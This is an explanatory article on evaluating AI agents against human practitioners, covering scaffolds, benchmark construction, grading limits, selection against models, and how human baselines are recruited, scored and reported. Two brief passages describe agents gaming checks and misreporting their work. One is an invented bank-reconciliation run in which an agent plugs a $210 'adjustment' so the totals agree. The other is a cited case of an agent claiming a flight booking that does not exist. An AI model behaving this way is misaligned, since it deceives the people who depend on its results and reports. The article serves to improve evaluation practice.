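# Evaluating language-model agents against human practitioners on multi-step operational tasks

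## Agents, practitioners and the claim being tested

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans, calls tools such as a file reader or a code interpreter, reads the results, and continues until it stops or runs out of budget. Researchers and companies now compare these agents with people who do the same work for a living, and some report that the agents do as well or better. Whether a firm should act on such a report depends on how the comparison was set up, starting with exactly what was tested as the agent.

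Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* that a bare model has no memory from one call to the next and no means of acting. The software around it, called the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), supplies the tools, prompts and memory and keeps the loop of model calls going. Any test of an agent is therefore a test of model and scaffold together, and a headline saying that "a model" beat accountants leaves out the scaffold's part in the result. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents four scientific tasks and varied the set-up, the information they gave the agent affected its scores more than the size of the model did. They tried only three sizes from one model family, with at most twenty minutes per attempt, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

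### One task from start to finish

A multi-step operational task is a piece of practical work that requires a chain of dependent actions in files, software or systems and ends in a result that somebody can assess. Closing a company's books at the end of a month is a good example. According to *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Mercor's description of its benchmark, this requires reasoning over incomplete records, knowing the company's context, moving between applications, and carrying figures through without error. Mercor hires professionals to write and grade such tests.

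A small invented example shows how an agent works through a task. A folder holds September's bank statement, an export of the company's cash ledger, some invoices, and a note from the finance manager, who wants the two balances reconciled. The bank balance is $52,050 and the ledger balance is $51,400. The agent lists the files, reads the note, and writes a plan to match every ledger entry to a line on the statement, explain whatever is left over, and put the result in a workbook. It then writes and runs a short matching script, which finds two unmatched items: a $900 cheque that the bank has not yet paid out and a $40 bank fee that nobody entered in the ledger. Together these would put the bank balance $860 above the ledger balance. The actual gap is $650, so $210 is still unexplained.

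In a careful attempt, the agent goes back to the script and finds that it matched on amount alone, so it paired two customer receipts of $210 with the same bank credit. After fixing the rule, the agent finds that the second receipt, dated 30 September in the ledger, did not reach the bank that month. Both sides now total $51,360, and the agent delivers a workbook with three explained items, a proposed entry for the fee, and a note that only October's statement can confirm the late receipt. In a careless attempt, the agent types in a $210 "adjustment" and delivers a workbook whose totals also agree.

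A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Two runs of the same agent on the same folder can end very differently. Wiedmann and colleagues attribute about 54% of the variance in their scores to repeating an identical configuration, so a single good run is weak evidence of how well an agent performs.

### Why this is harder to assess than a question with one answer

An examiner can grade a multiple-choice question with an answer key, but an examiner who checked only the final balance of the reconciliation would pass the carelessly prepared workbook.

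Much of the difficulty of multi-step tasks comes from dependence between steps. If an agent gets each of twenty steps right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never repairs them, it will complete the whole task correctly in 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of runs. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, the figure rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Real errors are not independent, and some steps matter far more than others, but the calculation shows why a modest difference in checking can produce a large difference in finished work. It also shows how much results depend on the scoring. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave licensed accountants month-end tasks whose requirements depended on one another so closely that one overlooked number could ruin a score.

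Then there are the routes. An accountant might do the matching with a script, with spreadsheet formulas or by eye, and a grader who insists on one of these will fail good work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, has a sharper case. In a simulated airline-booking task, the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. The grader marked a failure. (Whether the airline would have sided with the customer or the grader is another matter, and a real employer would have a view.)

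On some tasks, the correct response is to decline. *FinBalance* (2026), a reconciliation benchmark, includes 230 records with deliberate contradictions, such as invoices whose totals do not match or closing balances that conflict. A model fails if it produces a neat balance sheet from these records instead of flagging the conflict.

Finally, an agent can damage the things it works on. An agent that reconciles the accounts correctly but overwrites the original ledger export has left its employer worse off, and the workbook won't show it. *OfficeTown* (2026) has a larger version of the invented case above, with 35 starting files and three streams of discrepancies to trace, and it requires the supplied originals to stay unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of check more generally, comparing the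 files and records that should not have changed as well as those that should. The agent's own account can't replace this check because, as Anthropic's guide notes, an agent can announce that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

### Three claims that often travel together

In June 2026 the bookkeeping company Pilot announced Meridian, a system meant to cover the full scope of bookkeeping and financial reporting (Gaetano, 2026, *Pilot touts Meridian, says AI comparable to seasoned accountant*). A reader could take the announcement to claim that the agent can complete bookkeeping tasks, that it completes them as well as an experienced accountant, or that it could take over the accountant's job. These claims need different evidence, and there can be excellent evidence for one and none for the next.

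A tester can show that an agent can complete a task without testing a human. The tester needs a success criterion fixed in advance, enough runs to see how often the agent meets it, and some assurance that meeting it means having done the work. The last requirement fails more often than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues examined τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed 35%. The tasks the first agent passed were impossible by design (changing a non-refundable ticket, for instance), and the grader checked only that the booking records were unchanged. These figures are too old to show what agents can do now, but any new benchmark could have the same flaw.

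Testing the claim that an agent does a task as well as a practitioner requires a practitioner baseline: the measured or estimated performance of people who do such work for a living, on the same tasks, graded the same way, under conditions that the tester describes. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks could be better or worse than accountants, who might complete 60% or 95% of them. An agent could also match practitioners and still leave most of the work undone, since the licensed accountants in Barton's study averaged about 37%. Speed and quality need separate comparisons. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) found that agents prepared workpapers, the files in which an auditor records evidence and findings, considerably faster than auditors did, but that these workpapers could not consistently support an audit conclusion until someone corrected them.

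Scores on separate tasks cannot establish that an agent can do a practitioner's whole job. That would require evidence from a fair sample of everything the practitioner does, including work that arrives without written instructions. At least some of the evidence would have to come from agents working in real organisations over months. Test tasks reach only a small part of the practitioner's work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 benchmarks touch 924 of the 18,797 work tasks in the American occupational listing.

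### The parts of a comparison

Most disputes about the second claim turn out to be disputes about one link in a chain. In order, the links are these:

1. Tasks. Who wrote or collected them, from what body of work, and did anyone make them harder because models kept passing?
2. People. How many took part, with what qualifications, and how did the testers find them? *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state all three, and the demand suits bookkeeping equally well.
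3. Conditions. What time, tools, information and help did each side have?
4. Grading. Who or what judged the work, and did both sides face the same judge and the same criteria?
5. Scores. How did the testers turn many attempts into one number, and how uncertain is it?
6. Conclusion. Which of the three claims does that number support, and for which tasks?

Changing one part of a comparison while holding the rest fixed can reverse the result. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clean example in *When Agents Slow Down*. They took a past contest from AtCoder, a Japanese competitive-programming site, in which entrants spend days improving a solution to a problem with no known best answer. They rebuilt the contest's scoring program and let two agents, one running GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Opus 4.8, submit solutions without limit. They rated the agents and the original human contestants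 on a single scale by comparing their best solutions so far at each point in time.

The agents improved quickly and then plateaued. The contestants kept improving for days, and the top ten finishers eventually overtook both agents. With the same problem, people and scoring, a tester who set an early deadline would have reported that agents outperform elite programmers, while a late deadline would have reversed that conclusion.

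This example is limited evidence because it covers only one programming contest. Liu and colleagues also rated the agents only up to 72 hours but followed the humans for up to 264, so the later part of the comparison assumes that the agents' curves would have stayed nearly flat. In addition, the ten best finishers are an exceptional group to compare agents against. The wider group of fifty also kept improving, but Liu and colleagues do not report that they overtook the agents. The example is still useful, because this difference shows that the choice of people could also have changed the verdict.

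The choice of human participants can also make it unclear what a study is testing. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) recruited 20 experts for office tasks and found that they clearly outscored agents working alone, but the experts were free to use agents themselves. The result is good evidence that a skilled person adds something to an agent, but it doesn't show how well the same experts would have done unaided.

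### From ranking models to measuring them against people

For a long time, language models were usually compared only with each other. Chatbot Arena, an early and influential example, showed visitors two models' answers to the same prompt and turned their preferences into a rating similar to those used in chess. Such a rating measures which model people prefer, but not whether either model would satisfy an employer. The first agent benchmarks used tasks that more closely resembled work, but their scores were still most naturally compared with those of other models. TheAgentCompany simulated a software firm with 175 tasks, and OfficeBench included 300 office tasks across documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email.

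Evaluations first compared agents with humans in fields where human results already existed or where the testers were themselves close to the profession. MLE-bench, from 2024, graded agents on machine-learning problems against the past results of human competitors on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests. In the same year RE-Bench had human experts attempt research-engineering tasks for a fixed eight hours each. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reused those results, notes that the experts had access to AI tools, so their scores may overstate what unaided humans can do. The same paper began the practice of stating an agent's ability as a length of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* continues the series, using contractors who generally get the same instructions as the agents.

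Later benchmarks compared agents with professionals outside software. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe two in which experts judge a human's deliverable against an agent's: OpenAI's GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations, and the Remote Labor Index, which draws on projects that freelancers had sold. Other benchmarks still have no human score for comparison. *APEX-Agents* (2026) ranks agents by their first attempts at 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. Professionals wrote the tasks and estimated how long each would take, and the agents are scored with a rubric.

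The newer kind of benchmark has not replaced the older one. *ShellBench* (2026), published in November, surveys seven benchmarks for professional work and mentions a comparison with professionals only for GDPval, although Workspace-Bench also has one, with 20 experts. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), from the same month, says non-AI baselines are rare in tests of agents and aims to provide one. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours and access to an AI coding assistant.

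## Where the tasks come from

The choice of tasks determines a good part of the result of comparing an agent with a practitioner. Some designers buy finished projects from the people who did them. Others pay professionals to invent tasks, and others build a simulated workplace in which a program checks the outcome.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses real projects, bought mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. Mercor paid bankers, consultants and lawyers to devise the tasks in *APEX-Agents*. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated planning problems from operations research, the branch of mathematics that deals with problems such as delivery routes, staff rosters and production schedules. The February 2026 scores in the table come from a review by Brand and Burnham.

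| | Freelance projects | Professionals' invented tasks | Simulated planning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 480 | 107 |
| Fields | 23 Upwork categories, mainly design and multimedia | Investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, 160 tasks each | Eight areas, including manufacturing, transport, healthcare and energy |
| Human time | Mean 28.9 hours, median 11.5 (freelancers' own reports) | Mean 1.82 hours (experts' estimates) | Not reported; agents get 45 minutes |
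| Top score at publication | 2.5% (October 2025) | 24.0% (January 2026) | 35.5% (June 2026) |
| Later top score | 4% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | – |

Agents have improved since February, but newer scores may refer to a different edition of the tasks. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran Mercor's tasks on a June copy of their software, and notes that its scores are not directly comparable with those on Mercor's public leaderboard, where models use a later copy and maximum reasoning effort.

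### How the designers made them

Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They received 550 projects, threw out more than half, and added a few dozen pieces of digital work from elsewhere. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the deliverable the human professional produced. One project is to make a 3D model and five short animations to advertise a pair of earbuds.

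Clients paid for most of the work, so it is hard to call the tasks contrived. Their average length also matches that of 275 jobs the researchers sampled from Upwork. However, a project entered the set only if a reasonable client would have accepted the human deliverable, so the humans have a perfect record by design, and jobs that a freelancer botched or abandoned are missing. The freelancers also chose which samples to sell, and may have picked work they were proud of.

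For *APEX-Agents*, Mercor created realistic work materials by putting experts into teams, giving them roles such as partner, analyst and client, and having them run a project for five to ten days. The teams wrote emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slide decks. This material became a "world", a simulated office with mail, chat, a calendar and 166 files on average. The experts then wrote tasks that an agent can carry out using those files. Other experts, who had not seen the tasks before, attempted 96 of them. They took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70, and their attempts exposed a minor fault in about one task in ten. Mercor does not report how many of these attempts would have passed.

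Li and colleagues took the setting or the mathematical core of 49 tasks from research papers and application studies. Another 29 came from an older benchmark, 19 from operational scenarios and 10 from public datasets. The designers added business rules and data files, and tuned the numbers so that no trivial plan would work. In some tasks, the situation changes after the agent submits a plan, and the agent must replan while some earlier commitments stay binding.

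A hidden program does the checking. It first rejects any plan that breaks a hard rule, such as a capacity limit, and then compares the plan's cost with that of a reference plan. Where a sound lower limit on cost exists, the quality score is

q = ½ × (1 + (R − O) / (R − B)), with the part in the outer brackets held between 0 and 2.

O is the cost of the agent's plan, R is the cost of the reference plan, and B is a cost that no plan can beat. A plan passes if q is above 0.4. If R is 1,000 and B is 950, any valid plan costing less than 1,010 passes. If B is 998, the plan must cost less than 1,000.4. The test therefore gets stricter as the cost of the designers' own plan gets closer to B, which has little to do with what a depot manager would accept. The top agent, running GPT-5.4, produced valid plans for 61 of the 107 tasks, and 38 of them passed, though some of the other 23 might have been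 usable.

### Selection against models

While drafting tasks for *APEX-Agents*, the experts could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise them after seeing the output. This is reasonable because a test that every model passes can't rank models, but the resulting tasks are no longer a sample of the profession's work.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A firm has 100 month-end tasks, of which 80 are routine and 20 awkward. An agent completes 90% of the routine tasks and 20% of the awkward ones, for a total of 76. The firm's accountants complete 95% and 70%, for a total of 90. A test author runs the agent once on every task and discards those it passes, which leaves about 8 routine tasks and 16 awkward ones. On a second run, the same agent completes about 10 of these 24, or 43%, and the accountants complete about 19, or 78%. The filtering alone has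 widened the gap from 14 percentage points to 35.

Authors who revise their tasks can push this further. Suppose the author adds four complications to each awkward task, say a second currency, a missing statement, a late correction and a misleading memo. If accountants handle each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, their completion rate on these tasks falls from 70% to 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or about 46%. The current agent fails nearly all of them, so the author is satisfied. A year later, a new agent completes 60%, and somebody announces that it outperforms accountants. It does, on tasks that grew out of a fifth of their work and that the author then made harder than the originals. Selection that first exaggerated the agent's weakness now exaggerates the accountants'. (Barton's licensed accountants are a reminder that practitioners can do badly on tasks from their own field.)

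It is hard to say how much of this happened in Mercor's set. Brand and Burnham also find it unclear how far the revisions pulled the tasks away from actual work. The three models available to the task writers scored 18.3%, 18.4% and 18.4%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not among them, scored 23.0% and 24.0%, although Flash would normally score lower than the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Selection against particular models would produce this pattern, but so would other differences between the models. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, and Flash used about eight times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) as Pro did. Grok 4, which was also unavailable to the task writers, scored lower than all five.

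Selection can also exclude whole categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of the projects in them, though they did not remove individual projects from other categories for that reason. The 2.5% and 4% scores therefore describe a freelance market without most of its writing jobs, which is harder for a language model than the full market.

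Li and colleagues used an agent during construction for nearly the opposite purpose, to check that the tasks could be solved. The agent tried to solve each draft task from the public files alone. When it failed, the designers looked for faults in the data, the wording and the checking program, as well as in the agent's solution. They repeated this until the task had a valid reference solution. This helps to exclude impossible tasks, which make agents look worse than they are, but it may favour problems that an agent can at least start to solve.

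### What the grader can handle

A benchmark needs tasks whose results can be graded, and each grading method excludes some kinds of work. Human graders viewed the deliverables from the freelance projects in a web browser, so Mazeika and colleagues excluded desktop and mobile applications. They also excluded search-engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear, and work that requires talking to a client or belonging to a team. Much of what remained was video, 3D models, graphics and sound. Brand and Burnham observe that models are generally weaker at such work than at text, so choosing tasks that suited this grading method has probably lowered the scores.

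Privacy is another obstacle. Mazeika and colleagues built their benchmark from authentic projects, and they dropped most legal categories because real legal files contain private information about people. Mercor's benchmark includes plenty of legal work, but the clients' problems are made up. Of its 33 worlds, 22 contain only fictional entities, and most of the others put real companies into fictional situations.

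Automatic grading also limits the range of tasks, though less visibly, because it favours work with a definite answer. In *APEX-Agents*, 422 of the 480 tasks require only a written reply, and 92 have a single criterion, often one number. Li and colleagues excluded forecasting, open-ended consulting and anything else that would be hard to score automatically. They acknowledge that real operations research projects often involve negotiating with stakeholders and making policy judgments, which their benchmark leaves out.

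Requiring that results be checkable can even change the task itself, for example from designing a game to copying one. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) collected 1,490 task instances from experts in 55 fields, many of them past projects that had taken days or weeks. In June 2026, 323 of these still awaited final quality control. The paper's guidelines exclude a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because there is nothing definite to check. They allow a request to reproduce a particular existing game, because a program can compare the maps and the characters' attributes with the original.

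After all this filtering, large parts of the economy have no benchmark. Sun and colleagues mapped 16 earlier benchmarks onto their 55 fields and found 13 fields that none of them covered. The freelance projects covered 14 fields, and SWE-bench, a well-known set of software repairs, covered 5. A language model helped with the classification, and the count ignores how many people work in each field. The 55 fields also leave out much of American employment, because Sun and colleagues kept only occupations whose main product is made on a computer. That left 117 occupation codes, compared with 867 in the federal classification. Mercor's map of benchmarked work tasks also suggests that benchmarks miss large parts of the economy.

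### Tidy packages and cluttered folders

One of Mercor's tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings per share from a dated set of accounts. Almost any current agent could do the division if given only those two files. In Mercor's world, the agent first has to find them among well over a hundred others, and Brand and Burnham note that these include duplicates and half-finished work from unrelated projects. They can't say how closely this deliberate mess resembles a real office, and it would be difficult for anyone to find out without access to many private file systems.

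The freelance projects are much tidier. Each brief and its inputs came from the professional who had already finished the job, and Mazeika and colleagues asked for anything that was missing. The agent therefore works from a description written by someone who knew how the work turned out. Brand and Burnham think such complete, orderly materials are fairly realistic for freelancers, who usually start with little context. They are less realistic for an employee, who must first work out which files on a shared drive still matter.

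Tidy tasks don't always favour the agent. The instructions in both sets forbid it to ask questions, whereas a freelancer with a vague brief would message the client. The planning problems supply all the information the agent needs, but spread it over several interdependent files, which can make it hard to follow. Li and colleagues trace 54.8% of failed attempts to how the agent set up the problem, for example by overlooking an operational rule or building a model too unwieldy to yield a plan.

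### Why the scores lie so far apart

In February 2026, graders judged the best agent's work at least as good as a professional's in 74% of comparisons on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. In June, the best agent on Agents' Last Exam earned full marks on 24.0% of the 152 public tasks. The gap reflects differences in both the scoring and the work, not a decline in agents' abilities. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, with the necessary material supplied or available on the web, while Agents' Last Exam includes injection-mould simulation, chest X-rays and orchestral transcription.

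OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Sun and colleagues picked out 105 of their own tasks that need only a Linux machine, and the same agent completed 23.3% of them. They classify Terminal-Bench tasks as taking minutes to hours and their own as taking hours to weeks.

The scoring rules in Agents' Last Exam all come from one scheme, but the choice of tasks still affects scores more than the choice of agent. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest tier, 22.7% in a tier that covers every field, and none in the hardest. Using a different model with the same scaffold changed the overall score by up to 16.8 percentage points, and using a different scaffold with the same model changed it by 4.9 to 7.2 points.

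The tiers are slightly circular evidence, however. Sun and colleagues describe the easiest tier as work that current agents can partly complete and the hardest as work on which most agents score zero, so an average below 1% on the hardest tier mostly follows from its definition. The differences between fields are more persuasive because they come from the subject matter. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but less than 25% in education.

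The mix of difficulty tiers also affects the overall pass rate. The public set contains all 38 of the hardest tasks, while the private pool has proportionally more easy ones. Sun and colleagues found a higher pass rate when they ran one agent on the full pool. Without the 38 hardest tasks, Codex's pass rate would be about 32% instead of 24.0%.

Neither figure shows whether the agent is worse than a practitioner, because Sun and colleagues report no human attempts at the packaged tasks. The experts had finished their original projects, but they had days or weeks, and no hidden program checked their work. A second expert, given the same package and the agent's five hours, might also often miss full marks. For example, the orchestral task requires turning a recording into a printed score and a music file and supplying a screenshot of the notation software, so a musician who transcribed every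 note correctly but forgot the screenshot would score zero.

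## Measuring the human practitioners

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks against a checklist and found that only six reported results from people. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) describes a similar gap in tests modelled on cognitive science, many of which are said to measure human-like performance but include no human data.

A paper can report a human score without making clear who produced it. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 374 everyday digital tasks, mostly in Chinese, based on questions people had posted on sites such as Zhihu and Douyin. Humans completed 69.25% of the tasks, while the best agent, a product called Manus, completed 35.29%. The main text does not report who these humans were, how many took part, what they were paid or how long they had. Their score equals 259 of the 374 tasks, which suggests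 one human result per task, but those results could have come from one person or many.

The paper gives more detail about the people who prepared the tasks. Dozens of annotators helped to produce them. Two respondents then answered each task separately, and a third stepped in where they disagreed. If the human score came from similar people, it measures how often one annotator reaches the answer others had agreed on. That makes it a useful check on whether the questions are clear, and a 31% failure rate is high for questions that annotators had reworked to have a single answer. The score isn't a practitioner baseline, because the tasks cover work, study and daily life and belong to no single profession. Still, these agents, which are now old, did worse than some group of people. Li and colleagues attribute part of the gap to tools that failed to open a website or a recording, a problem the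 humans rarely had.

### Four sources of a human score

The most direct baseline comes from people who attempt the same tasks as the agent, with the same grader. In *AppSci-Bench*, where the task is to build a small AI application for a business client, human participants could question the same simulated client as the agent, and their work was scored the same way. These baselines are often too low because participants are seeing the files and software for the first time and may care less about the result than they would at work.

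Testers can avoid recruiting anyone by using work that professionals have already finished. This usually overstates human performance, as in the Remote Labor Index, where the human deliverables from freelance projects pass by design. A contest archive, such as the Kaggle results behind MLE-bench, can also include poor entries. But the entrants chose which contests to enter, and they worked to the contest's deadline rather than the agent's time limit.

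Asking experts to estimate how long a task takes costs even less. In *APEX-Agents*, the task writers' estimates were about 24% too long for the tasks that new experts redid. (Mercor's own figure of 33% compares the experts' actual time with the estimate for the whole benchmark.) Overestimates make an agent appear to handle longer tasks than it does. Researchers also tend to use estimates where measurement is hardest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* relies on them for 21 tasks that had no successful human attempt. Time estimates also don't show how often a practitioner would complete the task correctly.

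Finally, some human scores come from people who are not specialists in the work. *OSWorld* (2024) tests agents on 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, including a spreadsheet, a browser and an image editor. Its human score of 72.36% came from computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not used the software before. Simular (2025), a company that develops computer-using agents, announced in December that its agent had outperformed humans on this benchmark with a score of 72.6%, a difference of less than one task. Even a large lead would have shown only that the agent was better than students who were new to the software.

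*OS-Omni* (2026), published in November, quotes the students' score simply as human accuracy, without describing who was tested. Errors in the benchmark may also have caused some of the students' failures. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a review of the benchmark, finds serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, including wrong answer keys and graders that are too strict or too lax. Agents face the same faulty tasks, but a developer who runs the benchmark many times, unlike a student with one attempt, can learn what a faulty grader accepts.

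### From a population to a set of attempts

A tester who wants a human baseline for the bank reconciliation described earlier first has to define the population. "Accountants" could mean bookkeepers in small firms, newly licensed accountants, or financial controllers with fifteen years of experience, and the right choice depends on whose work the agent is supposed to match. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This makes sense for general cognitive abilities, but it would set a very low bar for month-end accounts because most adults have never reconciled a ledger.

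Recruitment then determines how closely the participants resemble that population. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, observe that AI researchers often recruit whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. *SciPredict* (2026), a study of how well the results of scientific experiments can be predicted, describes its participants much better than most. Of its human baseline group, 74.4% had doctorates and 17.9% had master's degrees. The paper also gives their fields and countries, and the researchers matched each person's expertise to the subfield of the questions. Any screening should happen before the test and use separate questions, because removing participants after seeing their low scores raises the baseline.

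People also need practice with the test's software. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts by its human contractors. On tasks of five to fifteen minutes, the contractors spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A practice task would remove some of that time. *AppSci-Bench* let participants check that their finished work connected properly to the grading system, so that a connection mistake would not count as a professional failure.

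Testers should tell both the people and the agents what the grader requires. An accountant who submits a correct reconciliation as a PDF will fail if the grader opens only workbooks, but that result is little evidence of their accounting skill. Testers must also set a time limit and record how much of it people use. *VISTA* (2026) reports that human sessions for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, lasted 90 minutes, with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a cut-off at 30. A limit that is generous for a puzzle could be far too short for an audit, so testers usually need a pilot study to set it.

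The tester should also keep every attempt, including abandoned ones, along with any reason for stopping. A screen recording helps distinguish an accountant who couldn't find the missing $210 from one who stopped to collect a child from school.

### Who counts as an expert

Testers often use years of experience as evidence of expertise. The experts who contributed to *APEX-Agents* had 12.9 years of experience on average, and METR's contractors had about five. These figures show exposure to a field, but not skill or experience with the tasks being tested. A corporate lawyer with twenty years in mergers, for example, may never have handled an employment dispute. A licence is somewhat better evidence because somebody has tested the holder, but it covers a whole profession and may date from long ago. It can also guarantee little about performance on a particular test, as Barton's licensed accountants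 show.

Familiarity with the particular system may matter more than either. METR gave outside contractors issues from one of its own software repositories and compared their work with that of the repository's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one issue, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both produced work that could be merged without changes. On another, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before merging. The contractors were skilled professionals, but some didn't know the tools the repository used or had to remind themselves of a statistical method.

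The exact range is not reliable, since it comes from only four issues, one of which used a slight variant of the original. But a difference this large exceeds most gaps between an agent and a human baseline. An agent that works five times as fast as a newly hired bookkeeper might be no faster than one who has closed the same company's accounts every month for years.

Both comparisons are valid, depending on who would otherwise do the work. If the firm would bring in a temporary worker, a newcomer is the right baseline. If it would give the job to its own staff, the baseline should come from people who know its customers, habits and files. Newcomers are also the better choice for some tests. *VISTA* draws on GameWorld, another set of games, which two computer science graduate students had played. *VISTA* uses the less experienced player's results as a reference for first-time play.

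*SciPredict* offers a way to separate skill from context. Its participants answered the questions once, then received background material and answered them again. An accounting test could do the same by giving participants the folder alone, then adding a page of notes from the previous bookkeeper. The difference between the two scores would measure how much of the work depends on knowledge that an outsider lacks. It would probably underestimate this, because insiders don't write down everything they know.

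### Average, best, or at least one

Suppose five practitioners attempt the same task, and each independently has a 60% chance of success. Their average completion rate is 60%. The chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so at least one succeeds about 99% of the time. A majority succeeds 68% of the time, and all five succeed only 8% of the time. If the tester credits humans with every task that at least one of the five solved, an agent that completes 80% of such tasks scores below "humans" even though it outperforms the average practitioner.

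Practitioners' results are rarely independent. If five practitioners can all do the same 60% of the tasks and none can do the rest, their average success rate is 60%, and so is the share of tasks that at least one of them solves. Real groups fall somewhere between this complete overlap and independence, and only the individual results show where. The share solved by at least one practitioner describes what the group can do when somebody can recognise the right answer among five. A fair comparison would give the agent five attempts too.

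When only two people attempt each task, whether the agent outscores them can depend on which statistic is used to summarize their scores. *AppSci-Bench* reports both human scores for each of its seven tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, beside the agent's average over three successful builds with Claude Opus 4.8. The two people scored 0.45 and 0.74 on one task, and 0.43 and 0.66 on another. Across all seven tasks, the agent's average of 0.54 is higher than the average of the weaker human attempts (0.49), but lower than the average of all human attempts (0.58) and of the stronger ones (0.66). Comparing the agent with the stronger attempts unfairly favors the humans, because it uses the better of two human scores but an average of the agent's.

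*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had 21 to 30 college students play each of its games and compares agents with the top one, top three and top five players. If 25 players' scores followed a bell curve, the best player would be expected to score about two standard deviations above the mean, and the top five would average about 1.3. These are reasonable targets for an agent meant to excel, but calling any of them "human performance" would be misleading because most of the players scored below them.

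ARC-AGI-3 measures effort by counting the actions a player takes on each level. Its human baseline is the upper median of the action counts for first-time players who completed the level. If only two players finish a level, one in 100 actions and the other in 180, the baseline is 180. Leaving out the players who failed makes the baseline stricter, while taking the higher of two middle values makes it more lenient.

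Testers also sometimes compare different statistics. *OS-Omni* reports that its tasks take people 201 seconds on average, or 1.8 times as long as those in OSWorld. But the OSWorld figure of 112 seconds is a median. A substantial number of OSWorld's tasks took 900 seconds or more, which would raise its mean well above the median, so the ratio of the means is probably smaller than 1.8.

### Pay, fatigue and missing attempts

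Pay affects people's effort much more than an agent's. METR paid its contractors bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The bonuses encouraged them to work hard, but also to guess quickly or abandon a difficult task for one where they expected to earn more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* acknowledges both effects. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

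For one of its main sets of tasks, the paper measured how long each task takes using only the 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. This is defensible because many failures came from boredom, interruptions or missing expertise, none of which makes the task harder for an agent. But it also shortens the recorded times. For example, if six of ten accountants finish a reconciliation in two hours each, and the other four give up but would have needed five, the successful attempts average 2 hours. The average for all ten would have been 3.2 hours had they continued.

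Fatigue has received less attention. The two GameWorld players each attempted 170 tasks. Unlike an agent, a person tires over that many tasks, although practice may partly make up for it.

Participants may also use AI without saying so. METR recorded participants' screens and sound to prevent cheating, and excluded attempts in which they had used forbidden AI tools. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of how people delegate work to AI, excluded 35 of 293 online submissions for breaches such as trying to reach the answers behind the web page, and another 18 for failing comprehension checks. These were general online participants, so the rate of rule-breaking among licensed professionals could be quite different.

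| Problem | Human completion rate | Recorded human time | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives | Falls | Could rise or fall | Agent looks better |
| Fatigue | Falls | Rises | Agent looks better |
| Early quitting, counted as failure | Falls | Falls if all attempts count | Agent looks more capable, but slower |
| Failed attempts left out | Rises, up to 100% | Usually falls | Agent looks worse |
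| Undisclosed use of AI | Usually rises | Usually falls | Agent looks worse than it would against unaided people |

These errors can partly cancel out, but a tester who hasn't recorded them can't know whether they did. If a study openly allows AI, as *AppSci-Bench* did, readers at least know that the baseline is a person with an AI assistant.

### What testers report, and what they should

Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed published human baselines in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*. Romero and colleagues, who include Kevin Wei, describe the faults as widespread: samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different sets of questions for people and models, and no statement of how uncertain the human score was. Convenience samples often lower the human baseline, because students and crowd workers are easier to find than practitioners.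 The other faults can skew the result in either direction. If people take a shorter version of the test, for example, the effect depends on which questions were removed.

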